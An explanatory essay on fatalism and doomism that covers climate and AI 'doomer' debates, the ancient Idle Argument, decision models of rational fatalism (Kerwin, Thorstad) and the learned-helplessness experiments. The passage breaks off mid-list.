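# Fatalism and Doomism: When Accepting a Threat Leads to Inaction

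## What fatalism and doomism claim, and how they could lead to inaction

Fatalism is the belief that a bad outcome will come whatever one does, or whatever anyone does. Doomism is the public claim that nobody can any longer prevent a catastrophe, and a doomer, strictly speaking, is someone who believes that claim. In the 2000s people on internet forums about the end of cheap oil called themselves doomers. The word spread to climate change around 2019 and later to artificial intelligence. In both debates critics fear that the belief makes people give up, by a short route:

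1. The threat is real.
2. It is grave.
3. Nobody can prevent it.
4. So there is no point in acting.

A person who denies climate change rejects the claim that the threat is real. A pessimist accepts that the threat is real and grave and thinks a bad outcome is likely, but leaves open whether action could change it. Denial and fatalism may both lead to inaction, but they need different responses. More evidence of melting ice might persuade a denier, while a fatalist would probably take it as confirmation.

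Three neighbours on a riverside street receive a flood warning. The first insists that the river is not rising. The second, a pessimist, thinks the water will probably get in but that sandbags might keep it out. The third, a fatalist, thinks the water will get in with or without sandbags. If she doesn't put hers out for that reason, she has fallen into resignation, which means giving up action against a threat because one thinks action is useless. The dispute is about how often the belief, fatalism, leads to the conduct, resignation.

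Psychologists divide the belief that action could help into three parts. Response efficacy is the belief that a given action would reduce the threat (sandbags keep water out). Self-efficacy is the belief that one is able to carry the action out (I can lift the sandbags). Collective efficacy is the belief that people acting together can reduce the threat. A man with a bad back may believe that sandbags work but that he can't lift them. Someone else may believe that no single household can hold off the river, but that forty households could by building a wall along the bank. Climate change also depends on collective action. Almost no one's own emissions make a measurable difference, but it does not follow that collective action would be useless.

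A fatalist who believes nobody can prevent a flood could still carry her furniture upstairs. To conclude that there is no point in acting, she must also assume that prevention is the only thing worth attempting and that an inch of water is as bad as a metre.

Fatalism about one threat also differs from fatalism as a general outlook. In cultural theory, which explains people's views of risk by their views of society, writers such as Karl Dake (1992) used the word for a worldview whose holders keep out of public affairs and think that most of what happens in society is beyond their control. But someone can be a fatalist about the climate and still campaign energetically on housing. Evidence that people with the general outlook do little about climate change is therefore weak evidence about doomism.

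### The charge against doomism

The charge that doomism causes inaction comes largely from people who want more action, including some in the most alarmed parts of the climate movement. In *The faulty science, doomism, and flawed conclusions of Deep Adaptation*, Nicholas, Hall and Schmidt (2020), writing as members of the protest group Extinction Rebellion, criticised Deep Adaptation, a programme that the British academic Jem Bendell launched in 2018 to prepare people for the collapse of industrial societies. They wrote that collapse is not inevitable and that claiming it is "undermines the cause of the climate movement".

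Lamb, Mattioli and colleagues (2020) made the charge more systematically in *Discourses of climate delay*. They sorted twelve arguments used by people who accept climate change but justify doing little about it. The arguments are grouped by which of four questions the speaker answers with a no: is it our responsibility to act, are transformative changes necessary, is cutting emissions worth the cost, and is it still possible? Speakers who answer no to the last question "surrender" in one of two ways. Some argue that politics or human nature will defeat any strong policy. Doomists argue that catastrophe is already certain and that any action comes too late. In *How ‘discourses of delay’ are used to slow climate action*, written for a general audience, Lamb (2020) described speakers who grant that the problem is serious and leave the impression "that it is pointless to try".

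The list began with the co-authors' own suggestions, which they refined against written testimony to the Massachusetts legislature from 2013 to 2018 and selected media from Germany, Britain, Norway and the United States. This is a reasonable way to find out which arguments exist, but not how they affect listeners. Lamb and colleagues acknowledge that they measured neither the effects of the arguments nor how often people use them. They also allow that speakers may be sincere, although their summary refers to protecting the public from the "intended effects".

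They do make one causal claim about doomism, which is that doomist statements evoke fear and can leave people paralysed and resigned. They cite Hulme (2019), *Is it too late (to stop dangerous climate change)?*, an editorial introducing nine opinion essays. Hulme, a geographer at Cambridge, presents no new data and relies on earlier work about fear in climate communication. His example of the effects of terror also fits the claim poorly, because it describes rash action, which is close to the opposite of resignation. He argues that fear after the attacks of 11 September 2001 led many Americans to accept a reckless invasion of Iraq, and that fear about the climate may lead people to accept solar engineering, the deliberate reflection of sunlight away from the Earth.

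In *The New Climate War* (2021), the climatologist Michael Mann argues that despair about the climate benefits fossil fuel interests and their allies. He says they can no longer plausibly deny global warming and now try to delay the response by shifting attention from regulation to personal habits, setting campaigners against each other, promoting false solutions and encouraging despair. In an interview for Scientific American's *Climate Deniers Shift Tactics to ‘Inactivism’*, he asked, if people believe they have no agency, "then why take any action?"

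Mann's accusation contains two claims, that doomism benefits opponents of climate policy and that it leads people to give up, and he has better evidence for the first. He told Scientific American that he had no evidence of fossil fuel companies funding people like Guy McPherson, who predicted that life on Earth would last about ten more years. But he pointed to the conservative media networks that broadcast McPherson's interviews, which is some evidence that opponents of climate policy find doomism useful, or at least entertaining. Mann offered no data on whether viewers then gave up, only the question about agency.

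Mann has also widened the category to include "soft doomism", the view of people who do not predict extinction but imply that catastrophic impacts are unavoidable and that cutting emissions will not save us. He applies the term to Extinction Rebellion, although its members actively campaign for change. Mann and Hotez, in *Action on climate change faces new threat*, an excerpt from their 2025 book, extend it to the climate scientists Kevin Anderson and James Hansen. Hansen has called the international targets of 1.5°C and 2°C dead and argues for geoengineering, meaning large-scale intervention in the climate. Mann and Hotez think this is dangerous, and it may be, but Hansen has not given up, since he is arguing for a different remedy.

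Hulme (2021), in *The Manichean Mann*, complained that Mann traces nearly all disagreement to the fossil fuel lobby and makes enemies of people who seek solutions other than his. Hulme himself opposes doomism. He wrote that he had argued for fifteen years that warnings of imminent global catastrophe are neither "scientifically warranted nor politically constructive", but by his account Mann still put him on the wrong side.

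### The reply from those called doomers

People whom Mann calls doomers reply that they are saying what they think is true. *What If We Stopped Pretending?*, by the novelist Jonathan Franzen (2019), ran under a subheading about the need to admit "that we can't prevent it". In *Giving up false hope*, Schmitz (2019), a researcher at a sustainability institute in Potsdam, found Franzen's fatalism uncomfortable but thought it might do more to inspire thought and action than unrealistic optimism. In *The Coming Age of Climate Despair*, Haque objected to "doomer-shaming" and argued that institutions habitually play down risks for the sake of balance. The Canadian environmentalist David Suzuki declared the climate fight lost in 2025, and he is unlikely to have done so on behalf of an oil company.

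Doomers' sincerity is a good answer to an accusation of bad faith, but it does not show how their message affects an audience. A message can demoralise or rouse people whether or not it is true, so whether doomers are right about the climate and whether they cause inaction need separate evidence.

Some of them also deny that inaction follows. In *I read Michael Mann's The New Climate War* (Another End of the World, 2021), John Halstead, a climate organiser from Indiana, calls the link between limited agency and inaction an "unexamined assumption". He separates doomers, who expect collapse and either do nothing more or stockpile supplies for themselves, from "post-doomers", who expect it and ask how to adapt and help others. He says post-doomers still favour cutting emissions but think it is not enough. The distinction helps his own side but also concedes something to Mann, since the doomers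 Halstead describes behave roughly as Mann says they do.

In Resilience's *Toward radical responses to polycrisis* (2022), Bendell replied to reviewers who had called Deep Adaptation defeatist. He argued that it is defeatist only for people whose sole idea of victory is keeping industrial consumer societies going. As evidence against apathy, he cited the wave of activism by people who think it too late to avert catastrophe, and a public letter in which more than 200 scholars who anticipate disruption and collapse condemned corporate influence on climate policy. These cases show that resignation is not inevitable, but they cannot show that it is rare because they leave out people who have given up.

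Lamb and colleagues quote Franzen's essay as an example of doomism, which they say implies that cutting emissions is futile. Yet Franzen also wrote, in a passage that a critic quoted in the Benicia Independent, that there remained "a strong practical and ethical case for reducing carbon emissions", and that preventing even one devastating hurricane would be worth the effort. He accepts that nobody can prevent the catastrophe, but he doesn't conclude that action is pointless. Readers may still remember the essay's subheading and forget his case for cutting emissions. The same critic cited Andrew Winston, a writer on sustainable business, who argued similarly that if the world misses its 2°C target, people fight for 2.1°C, and then for 2.2°C.

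Because of that possibility, some people worry about alarm in general. A campaigner who never calls the situation hopeless may still leave an audience thinking it is. Funmibi Ogunlesi, whose organisation trains British climate campaigners, told the New Statesman (2021) that emergency framing can raise public concern but also backfires: "It fuels fatalism".

It is uncertain how much of this language the public encounters. In *Framing the climate crisis*, Merry and Mattingly looked for dread and fatalism in responses to reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science. They considered climate policy unusual because people are coming to see a problem they once thought solvable as beyond human control. They used software to analyse the wording of news stories and environmental groups' statements about reports from 2013 to 2022, and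 found only limited changes in tone and content, even as the reports described increasingly dire consequences. They suggest that the political system was under-reacting to new information. The finding counts against the view that despair has taken over mainstream coverage, but the study did not cover social media, where Mann and Hotez find most of their examples.

### p(doom) and the AI "doomer"

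A person's p(doom) is their stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. In arguments about AI, these figures often obscure the difference between "likely" and "unpreventable." People give them in interviews and surveys, often without saying what they assume. Some mean the chance of catastrophe if the present course continues, or if somebody takes a given step. Others mean the overall chance, which takes into account that governments or companies might change course.

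Suppose a researcher puts the chance of catastrophe at 40% if AI companies carry on as they are and at 10% if governments impose strict controls, and thinks the two courses equally likely. Her all-things-considered figure is

0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 10% = 25%.

She could honestly tell a journalist 40% or 25%, depending on how she interpreted the question. A colleague might think controls would be a waste of effort because the chance is 25% with or without them. His all-things-considered figure would be the same as hers, even though she thinks controls would cut the risk by thirty percentage points. The shared figure therefore wouldn't show which of them has a reason to campaign.

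The word "doomer" blurs the same distinction. In the AI debate, people apply it to almost anyone who thinks the risk is high. That includes the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who treated humanity's survival as very unlikely in his 2022 post "Death with Dignity", and people who put the risk at 10% or 20% and work on reducing it. Many people called doomers are asking for laws or treaties, which a doomer in the strict sense would think futile.

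Whether doomism does the damage its critics fear depends partly on whether a high chance of disaster, or even certain disaster, makes action pointless, which is a question of logic. It also depends on two questions of fact: whether people with fatalistic beliefs take fewer precautions and support policy less, and whether alarming messages make people fatalistic or mostly worry people who still believe something can be done. Even good answers from research on floods and climate change might not hold for AI, because most members of the public have no personal precautions against it to abandon.

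## When a high chance of disaster makes action pointless: arguments and models

### The Idle Argument

Philosophers in antiquity already knew the step from "it is going to happen" to "there is no point in acting". Aristotle remarked that if everything happened of necessity, nobody would need to deliberate or take trouble over anything. Later writers turned the thought into the Idle Argument, which got its name because anyone who accepted it would do nothing all his life. Cicero, in *de Fato* ("On Fate", 44 BC), tells it about a sick man wondering whether to see a doctor. With every premise written out, as in the entry on fatalism in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it goes roughly like this:

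1. If fate has settled that you will recover, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor.
2. If fate has settled that you will not recover, you will not recover whether or not you call a doctor.
3. Fate has settled one or the other.
4. So there is no point in calling a doctor.

Chrysippus, who led the Stoic school in the third century BC, needed an answer because the Stoics believed that fate settles everything. By Cicero's account, he replied that many fated events are tied to other events. Laius may be fated to father Oedipus, but he isn't fated to do so whether or not he sleeps with his wife. In the same way, the sick man may be fated to recover by calling a doctor. He will then recover, but not regardless of what he does, so the argument's first premise is false.

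Chrysippus allowed that some outcomes are simple, meaning they happen whatever anyone does. Cicero's example is that Socrates will die on a certain day. O'Keefe (2024), in *Notes to Ancient Theories of Freedom and Determinism*, calls this a poor example, since the day of Socrates's death depends on what he does. A better one is that Socrates will die at some time, which he can't prevent.

The argument can be made without fate, by saying only that it is already true today that the man will recover, or already true that he won't. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Chrysippus's reply defeats this version too, although philosophers still dispute where the argument goes wrong. The encyclopedia's *Ancient Theories of Freedom and Determinism* also explains a point made by Carneades, a later critic of the Stoics: a prediction of recovery is true because the patient recovers. The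 doctor cures him, and the truth of the prediction plays no part in the cure.

The same goes for predictions of disaster. Suppose a forecaster correctly predicts that the world will warm by more than 2°C. She may be right because governments will do too little, even though they could prevent that much warming by doing more. A doomer who concludes from her forecast that nobody can prevent it makes the same mistake as the sick man.

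### Probability and marginal effect

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* has a modern version of the argument, about a student who is wondering whether to study for an exam. He reasons that if he is going to pass, studying is wasted effort, and that if he is going to fail, studying is wasted effort too. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* lays out the same reasoning as a table:

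| | Will pass | Won't pass |
|---|---|---|
| Study | Pass, no fun | Fail, no fun |
| Don't study | Pass, fun | Fail, fun |

The bottom row looks better in both columns. But a table like this is a safe guide only if the choice of row doesn't affect which column the student ends up in, and studying makes the left-hand column more likely.

He should have worked out whether studying would raise his chance of passing enough to be worth giving up the evening. Suppose passing is worth 10 to him and a free evening is worth 2. If studying raises his chance of passing from 30% to 80%, studying is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 and going out is worth 0.3 × 10 + 2 = 5, so he should study. If studying raises his chance only from 30% to 40%, studying is worth 4 and going out is still worth 5, so he should go out. With these values, he should study whenever it adds more than 20 percentage points to his chance of passing,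 whether that takes him from 1% to 22% or from 70% to 91%.

What matters for his decision is therefore the marginal effect, the change in the probability of an outcome that one more unit of action brings about. An action is worth taking, as far as its results go, if

marginal effect × what is at stake > cost of the action.

The probability of disaster doesn't appear in this formula, though it limits how large the marginal effect can be. If the chance of disaster is 99%, a reckless act can add at most one percentage point, while a useful one could in principle remove up to 99. Rabies, for example, is almost always fatal once symptoms appear, but prompt vaccination after a bite almost always prevents it. For a bitten patient who would otherwise develop symptoms, death is almost certain without the vaccine, and the case for giving it promptly is overwhelming.

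"Disaster is very likely" implies "my effort is pointless" only with an added premise about how the risk responds to effort. Economists and philosophers have worked out some cases in which such a premise holds.

### Kerwin's model of rational fatalism

Economists usually expect people to behave more carefully as an activity becomes more dangerous. Kremer (1996), in *Integrating Behavioral Choice into Epidemiological Models of AIDS*, argued that people with many partners might instead become fatalistic as the risk of HIV rises, and cut back only slightly or even take more risks. Kerwin (2022), in *Scared Straight or Scared to Death*, sets out a simple model in which this response is rational.

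The person in the model weighs the pleasure of unprotected sex against the chance of becoming infected. A higher risk per act makes the next act more dangerous if she is still uninfected. It also raises the chance that she is already infected, in which case the next act can do her no further harm. When the risk per act is high enough, the second effect outweighs the first.

Let *x* be the chance of infection from one exposure and *n* the number of exposures. The chance of escaping infection every time is (1 − *x*)ⁿ, so the chance of having been infected is

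P = 1 − (1 − *x*)ⁿ.

One further exposure makes a difference only if the person escaped on all *n* earlier occasions and is infected on this one. The probability of that is *x*(1 − *x*)ⁿ. For someone with ten exposures that she can't avoid or undo, the figures are:

| Risk per exposure | Chance of infection from the ten | Added by one more |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 0.9 points |
| 5% | 40.1% | 3.0 points |
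| 10% | 65.1% | 3.5 points |
| 20% | 89.3% | 2.1 points |
| 50% | 99.9% | 0.05 points |

If each exposure carries a 5% risk of infection, she has good reason to refuse the eleventh. If the risk is 50%, she is almost certainly infected already, and refusing lowers her chance of infection by only a twentieth of a percentage point. If a campaign meant to frighten her into caution raised her estimate from 5% to 50%, it would remove nearly all of her selfish reason to be cautious.

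To find where the response reverses, Kerwin treats *n* as a quantity that can vary smoothly. The added risk from a little more exposure is then the rate at which P rises with *n*, which is −(1 − *x*)ⁿ ln(1 − *x*). The rate at which this in turn changes as *x* goes up is

(1 − *x*)ⁿ⁻¹ [1 + *n* ln(1 − *x*)].

While *x* is small the expression is positive, so a higher risk per act is a reason for fewer acts. It reaches zero when ln(1 − *x*) = −1/*n*, that is, when

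*x* = 1 − exp(−1/*n*).

Once the risk per act passes a certain threshold, raising it further means each additional act adds less expected harm, so a person who weighs harm against benefit will take more risks. The threshold is 63% for one exposure, 22% for four and about 10% for ten. The more exposures someone has already had or can't avoid, the lower the risk per act at which fatalism becomes rational.

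Kerwin counts two kinds of exposure as unavoidable: those that have already happened since the person's last negative test, and those that will happen whatever she decides now, because condoms break, she may not be able to refuse a partner, or her self-control will sometimes fail. Enough of either kind produces the result. The result also holds for an unselfish person who knows that he has HIV and wants to protect his partner. If he thinks transmission is nearly certain each time they have sex, he will conclude that his partner already has the virus and that protection is now pointless.

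The result depends on strict conditions. The harm must be all-or-nothing. If each exposure did separate damage, the eleventh would hurt as much as the first, and a higher risk would always be a reason for more care. The harm must also be irreversible, since a person who could expect a cure would again have something to protect. She must be unable to check her condition immediately, because a negative test would show that her past exposures had done no harm. Finally, the exposures must be unavoidable, since someone who could avoid all eleven, at 50% risk each, would cut her total risk from 99.95% to zero.

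People can also reason correctly from a false estimate of the risk. Kerwin reports that the average risk of catching HIV from one unprotected sex act with an infected partner is about 1 in 1,000. At that risk, the turning point comes only after about a thousand exposures, so hardly anyone who knew the true figure would have grounds for fatalism. Experiments, including Kerwin's field trial in Malawi and a later study of COVID-19, test whether people who overestimate the risk behave as the model predicts.

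Fatalism that is rational for each person can still make everyone worse off. Kremer pointed out that if the most sexually active people cut back by a smaller proportion than cautious people, they make up a growing share of the available partners. Each new partner then becomes riskier, which gives the most active people more reason to be fatalistic.

Climate change fits the model badly, because most of its harm grows with each further tonne of carbon dioxide. Human extinction fits much better, because it is irreversible and all-or-nothing. For example, an AI company might be about to build a system with some chance of killing everyone, while expecting ten rivals to build equally dangerous systems whatever it does. If each system carries a 5% risk, the company's own adds about three percentage points to the total. If each carries a 50% risk, it adds only about a twentieth of a point, and the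 company's managers could tell themselves that abstaining would achieve almost nothing. They would be right only if nothing they did could stop the other ten.

### When effort shifts the odds

Kerwin's model covers a person deciding whether to add to a danger, whereas people who campaign or do research against a catastrophe are trying to reduce one. Nobody has a formula for how much a given amount of work improves the chance of survival. One convenient assumption is that the same amount of work always shifts the log-odds of survival by the same amount.

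The odds of survival are the chance of survival divided by the chance of catastrophe, so a 50% chance is odds of 1 and a 10% chance is odds of 1/9. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. Yudkowsky used the same scale in "Death with Dignity". Suppose a programme of work adds 0.1 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by about 1.105. Starting from 50%, the odds rise from 1 to 1.105 and the chance of survival rises to 52.5%, a gain of 2.5 percentage points. The gain is 0.9 points from 10%, and only 0.1 points from either 1% or 99%.

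On this assumption, near-certain doom does weaken the case for effort. The case is about 25 times weaker when survival has a 1% chance than when it has an even chance, but it is just as weak when survival has a 99% chance. As far as this calculation goes, someone who gives up at 1% has no better reason than someone who doesn't bother at 99%.

Even the small gain may be well worth having. About eight billion people are alive, so cutting the chance that they all die by a tenth of a percentage point saves eight million lives on average. One person's work will rarely shift the log-odds by close to 0.1, but a millionth of that shift would still save about eight lives on average.

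The curve is an assumption, however, and the conclusion depends on it. It is plausible where many influences add up and the outcome turns on their total, as in an election. Canvassers can change the result in a close constituency and almost never do in one that splits 90 to 10. But the work might instead remove a fixed fraction of the risk, as a vaccine does, or a fixed number of percentage points. The table compares these possibilities, with the amounts chosen so that all three agree at an even chance:

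| Chance of survival at the start | Work adds 0.1 to the log-odds | Work removes 5% of the risk | Work removes 2.5 points of risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 points | 5.0 points | 2.5 points |
| 10% | 0.9 points | 4.5 points | 2.5 points |
| 50% | 2.5 points | 2.5 points | 2.5 points |
| 90% | 0.9 points | 0.5 points | 2.5 points |
| 99% | 0.1 points | 0.05 points | 1.0 points (all that is left) |

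If work on a threat removes a fixed fraction of the risk, the case for it is strongest when doom is nearly certain. So a person who says that effort is pointless because his p(doom) is 99% should explain why the risk is so high. The more separate things that must all go right, the less anyone gains by fixing one of them. If a single hazard has a 90% chance of killing everyone, removing it raises the chance of survival from 10% to 100%. If there are two independent hazards of that size, removing one raises the chance of survival only from 1% to 10%.

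### Thorstad's result on repeated risk

The same difficulty arises when dangers follow one another in time. Some philosophers hold that reducing existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, is astronomically valuable because so many future lives depend on it. Many of them also think the risk is high; Toby Ord, for example, put it at one in six by 2100. Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that these two beliefs fit together badly, since a high risk can make reducing it less valuable.

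His basic model, which he takes from Ord, has a constant risk *r* of extinction in every century and a constant value *v* for every century that humanity survives. The chance of getting through the next *i* centuries is (1 − *r*)ⁱ, so the expected value of the future is

*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

At a risk of 20% per century, the whole future is worth only four centuries like this one. At 0.1% it is worth 999.

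Now suppose that somebody cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leaves later risks as they were. The chance of surviving the century goes from 1 − *r* to 1 − (1 − *f*)*r*, an increase of *fr*. Surviving it brings *v* for the century itself and then the expected value of everything afterwards:

*v* + *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* = *v*/*r*.

The value of the cut is the extra chance of survival multiplied by what survival brings:

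*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*.

The gain does not depend on the risk *r*. Halving a 20% risk adds ten percentage points to the chance of reaching a future worth five centuries, a gain of half a century. Halving a 2% risk adds only one point, but the future is worth fifty centuries, so the gain is the same. A pessimist has a larger risk to reduce but a less valuable future to protect, and these two effects cancel exactly.

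It may be unfair to compare equal fractions, since halving a large risk is probably harder than halving a small one. Thorstad therefore also considers a cut of a fixed absolute size *d*, from *r* to *r* − *d*. Its value is

*d* × *v*/*r* = *dv*/*r*,

which falls as *r* rises. Taking one percentage point off a 20% risk is worth a twentieth of a century, and taking one point off a 2% risk is worth half a century. In this version pessimism counts directly against the effort.

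The reason is much the same as in Kerwin's model. The risks of later centuries correspond to the exposures that a person can't avoid. Someone who saves humanity from this century's dangers leaves it still facing the next century's, and if those are just as bad, she hasn't gained it much time.

Thorstad's paper does not justify giving up on reducing existential risk. He accepts that doing so may be quite valuable, and a tenth of the value of a century of human life is an enormous amount of good by any ordinary standard. He disputes the claim that reducing the risk is worth astronomically more than, say, relieving poverty.

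A high risk still weakens the case for action if the future grows more valuable over time. If each century is worth more than the one before by a constant amount, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth half a present century when the risk is 20% per century, and fifty present centuries when it is 0.2%. If all centuries are equally valuable, even a 10% cut in the risk of every century is worth only five-ninths of a century when the risk is 20%.

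The best reply is that the risk may be high only for a limited time. The astronomer Carl Sagan called this period the time of perils: a civilisation acquires the power to destroy itself and, if it survives, learns to control that power. Let the dangerous period last *N* centuries, and let S be the value of the safe future after it. A cut of a fraction *f* in this century's risk is then worth

*fv*[1 − (1 − *r*)ᴺ] + *fr*(1 − *r*)ᴺ⁻¹S.

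The first part can never exceed *v*, so if the total value is large, nearly all of it must come from the last part. With a risk of 20% during the dangerous period and 0.1% afterwards, Thorstad finds that a 10% cut in risk is worth 16 centuries if the period lasts two centuries, 2.8 if it lasts ten, and 0.1 if it lasts fifty. The later risk matters as much as the length of the period. If the risk falls only to 1%, the value of the cut for a two-century period drops from 16 centuries to 1.6.

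The factor *r*(1 − *r*)ᴺ⁻¹ has the same form as the chance of being infected by one more exposure, with the *N* − 1 later dangerous centuries in place of the unavoidable exposures. If only this century is dangerous, *N* − 1 is zero, and pessimism about this century strengthens the case for effort. A 10% cut in this century's risk is then worth 20 centuries when that risk is 20%, and 2 centuries when it is 2%. Pessimism about later centuries weakens the case, but few people have those centuries in mind when they state a p(doom).

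Thorstad doubts that the danger will pass so quickly. He says nobody has explained how humanity would become wise enough, soon enough, to cut the risk many times over. He objects that Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model, in which richer societies spend more on safety, treats consumption as the source of danger, when most pessimists blame new technology. He also thinks that settling other planets would protect people from asteroids but not from engineered pandemics or hostile AI. Rendall (2024), in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, disagrees with him about space settlement, though he too suspects that humanity is doomed in the long run without "a real game-changer".

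In a footnote, Thorstad sets aside the possibility that advanced AI could end the dangerous period by helping to control the other risks. This is a large omission for the AI debate, because many people with a high p(doom) expect AI either to kill everyone within decades or to make the world much safer, and either outcome would make the dangerous period short. Quoting Thorstad's formula against them without first arguing that this expectation is wrong would be a mistake.

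### What remains when the marginal effect is near zero

Suppose someone concludes from an honest calculation that her effort would hardly change the probability of catastrophe. She should first ask how sure she is. If she puts the chance of survival at 1%, the log-odds model gives a gain of 0.1 percentage points for the programme of work described above. But if she thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the true figure is 50%, where the same work would gain 2.5 points, her expected gain is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 2.5, or about 0.6 points, nearly six times as much.

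Doubt has an even stronger effect in Thorstad's model. Someone who thinks a risk of 20% per century and a risk of 0.1% are equally likely should average the values of the future under each. These are 4 and 999 centuries, so the future is worth about 500. Averaging the risks instead gives about 10%, which would make the future worth only nine centuries. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, applies this to the economists Nicholas Stern and Yew-Kwang Ng, whose estimates of the yearly risk of extinction differ at least tenfold. If both are equally credible, the right valuation is much closer to the one that follows from Ng's lower figure. This reasoning gives pessimists grounds for hope only to the extent that the lower estimate is credible. But a person does need to be very confident that the risk is high and lasting before it removes most of her reason to act.

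A campaigner who concludes that action is pointless may also have calculated the wrong probability. If the world is certain to miss a climate target, her work can't change that, but it can still reduce the damage, which is why Andrew Winston argues for fighting for the next tenth of a degree. Even if extinction is certain, and can't be made less severe, it may still be possible to delay it. Few people regard medicine as futile because all patients eventually die, and delaying a certain catastrophe by ten years would give eight billion people ten more years to live.

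When people can neither prevent nor delay a disaster, they can still prepare for it, like the householder who carries her furniture upstairs. Thorstad gives an example in which even preparation is impossible. A person who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of the coming weekend, and a long and happy life ahead if he survives, should spend heavily on getting through the weekend. If he faces the same daily risk for a whole year, he will almost certainly die whatever he does, and he would do better to make his remaining time as happy as possible. This change of aim would look like resignation to anyone who cared only about his survival.

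Other reasons for acting don't depend on results. An engineer may refuse to work on a system that she thinks will kill people, even though she knows somebody else will build it just as fast. Someone who judges acts only by their consequences will say she gave up her salary for nothing. Most people would probably think better of her than that, and many moral traditions hold that a person has a duty not to take part in a grave wrong, whether or not it goes ahead without her. This duty is a better reason to refuse to contribute to a catastrophe than to spend evenings campaigning against it, since a hopeless campaign takes time and effort and helps nobody.

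Finally, an action that achieves almost nothing alone may achieve a great deal when others join in. Suppose eleven AI companies are each about to build a system with a 50% chance of killing everyone. If ten of them go ahead, the eleventh reduces the total risk by only a twentieth of a percentage point by abstaining. If all eleven abstain, the risk falls from 99.95% to zero. Each company's managers can truthfully say that abstaining alone would achieve almost nothing, but if they all go ahead for that reason, they will almost certainly cause the catastrophe they regard as unavoidable.

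Philosophers disagree about what follows for a person deciding alone. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Computer Scientists* illustrates the disagreement with a voter who is thinking of staying at home. The question is whether she should count the loss of only her own vote or of the votes of everyone similar enough to reach the same decision. Under causal decision theory, the standard approach, she counts only what her own act causes, but under logical decision theories she may count the other votes too, as long as those voters really do reason as she does. That condition is hard to check, so it would be rash to rest the case for action on it.

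People who can talk to one another have a less controversial solution. On the riverside street that needs forty households to build its flood wall, a householder can ask each neighbour to promise to help on condition that all the others do. They lose nothing by promising if the plan fails, and once thirty-nine households have promised, whether the street floods depends on the last one.

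## Experiments that changed people's sense of control or of risk

### Shocks that only some dogs could stop

The models of rational fatalism describe when a person would be right to give up, but experiments are needed to show when people do. The most famous of these experiments began in the 1960s, when two graduate students at the University of Pennsylvania accidentally found that dogs given a series of inescapable electric shocks later failed to escape shocks they could easily have escaped. Overmier and Seligman (1967) confirmed the finding and suggested that the dogs had learned to be helpless. But the dogs might have failed to escape because the shocks themselves had harmed them, not because they had been unable to stop them.

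Seligman and Maier (1967), in *Failure to Escape Traumatic Shock*, separated the two explanations with three groups of eight dogs. Each dog in the first group hung in a hammock with its head between two panels and received 64 shocks to its hind feet. All eight learned to stop each shock by pressing a panel. The second group received the same number of shocks, matched in length to the first group's, but their panels did nothing, and most of these dogs stopped pressing after about thirty shocks. The third group received no shocks.

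The next day the experimenters put every dog in a box with a shoulder-high barrier across the middle. Ten seconds after the lights dimmed, the floor delivered a shock, which the dog could stop by jumping the barrier. Of the eight dogs whose panels had done nothing, six failed to escape on at least nine of ten trials. One of the eight dogs that had not been shocked the day before did as badly, and none of those with working panels did. A week later, five of the six helpless dogs failed on all ten further trials.

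Both shocked groups had endured the same amount of shock, so the difference had to come from control. Seligman and Maier defined control by comparing two probabilities. A dog has control if

P(shock stops | it presses) ≠ P(shock stops | it doesn't press).

When the shock is equally likely to stop whatever the dog does, the marginal effect of its actions is zero. Seligman and Maier argued that the dogs learned in the hammock that they couldn't stop the shock, and went on expecting this in the box, where they could stop it by jumping the barrier. Some of the helpless dogs occasionally did so, but then went back to enduring the shock. If people respond in the same way, one success may not be enough to cure resignation.

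The same researchers found that they could both prevent and reverse the effect. In a second experiment, nine dogs practised escaping from the box before they received inescapable shocks in the hammock. They did not become passive afterwards, and during the shocks they pressed the useless panels more than dogs that had not practised. In *Alleviation of Learned Helplessness in the Dog*, Seligman, Maier and Geer (1968) report curing dogs that were already helpless by repeatedly forcing them to make the movement that stopped the shock.

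### Students, noise and explanations for failure

*Locus of Control and Learned Helplessness* (Hiroto, 1974) adapted the design for 96 psychology students, using a loud tone instead of shocks. One group could stop the tone by pressing a button, another had a button that did nothing, and a third skipped this stage. All the students then used a box with a sliding knob. A red light gave five seconds' warning, and they could prevent or stop the tone by moving the knob to the correct end, which alternated between trials. Students whose button had done nothing failed on more than half of the 18 trials, compared with 13% for those with a working button and 11% for those who had skipped the first stage.

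Hiroto did not expose the two groups to the same amount of noise. Students with the useless button heard all five seconds of every burst, while those with the working button heard 1.4 seconds on average. He replied that both groups rated the tone about equally unpleasant, which makes extra stress a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out.

Hiroto also varied what he told the students before the second stage. This part of the experiment is closer to doomism because it tested the effect of telling people that an outcome was largely beyond their control. He told half of the students that stopping the tone depended on their skill, and the others that the experimenter controlled the solution and that, for them, it was a guessing game. The students who were told they were guessing reacted more slowly. They also took the precaution of moving the knob during the warning light, before the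 tone began, about half as often (3.2 times in 18 trials, compared with 6.1). But they were not significantly more likely to let the tone run to the end.

Hiroto and Seligman (1975) then found that helplessness carried over from one kind of task to another. Students did worse at anagrams after being unable to stop a noise, and worse at stopping a noise after struggling with insoluble problems. But people who fail at one thing don't usually go on to fail at everything, so the theory needed to explain how far helplessness spreads.

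Abramson, Seligman and Teasdale (1978), in *Learned Helplessness in Humans*, proposed that it depends on how people explain their lack of control. On their account, a person notices that nothing she does makes a difference, looks for a cause, and forms an expectation about the future from the cause she settles on. They classified causes in three ways:

- A lasting cause makes her expect to be helpless again next month, while a passing one does not.
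- A general cause makes her expect to be helpless at other tasks, while a specific one affects only the task at hand.
- A cause in herself, rather than in the world, also lowers her self-esteem.

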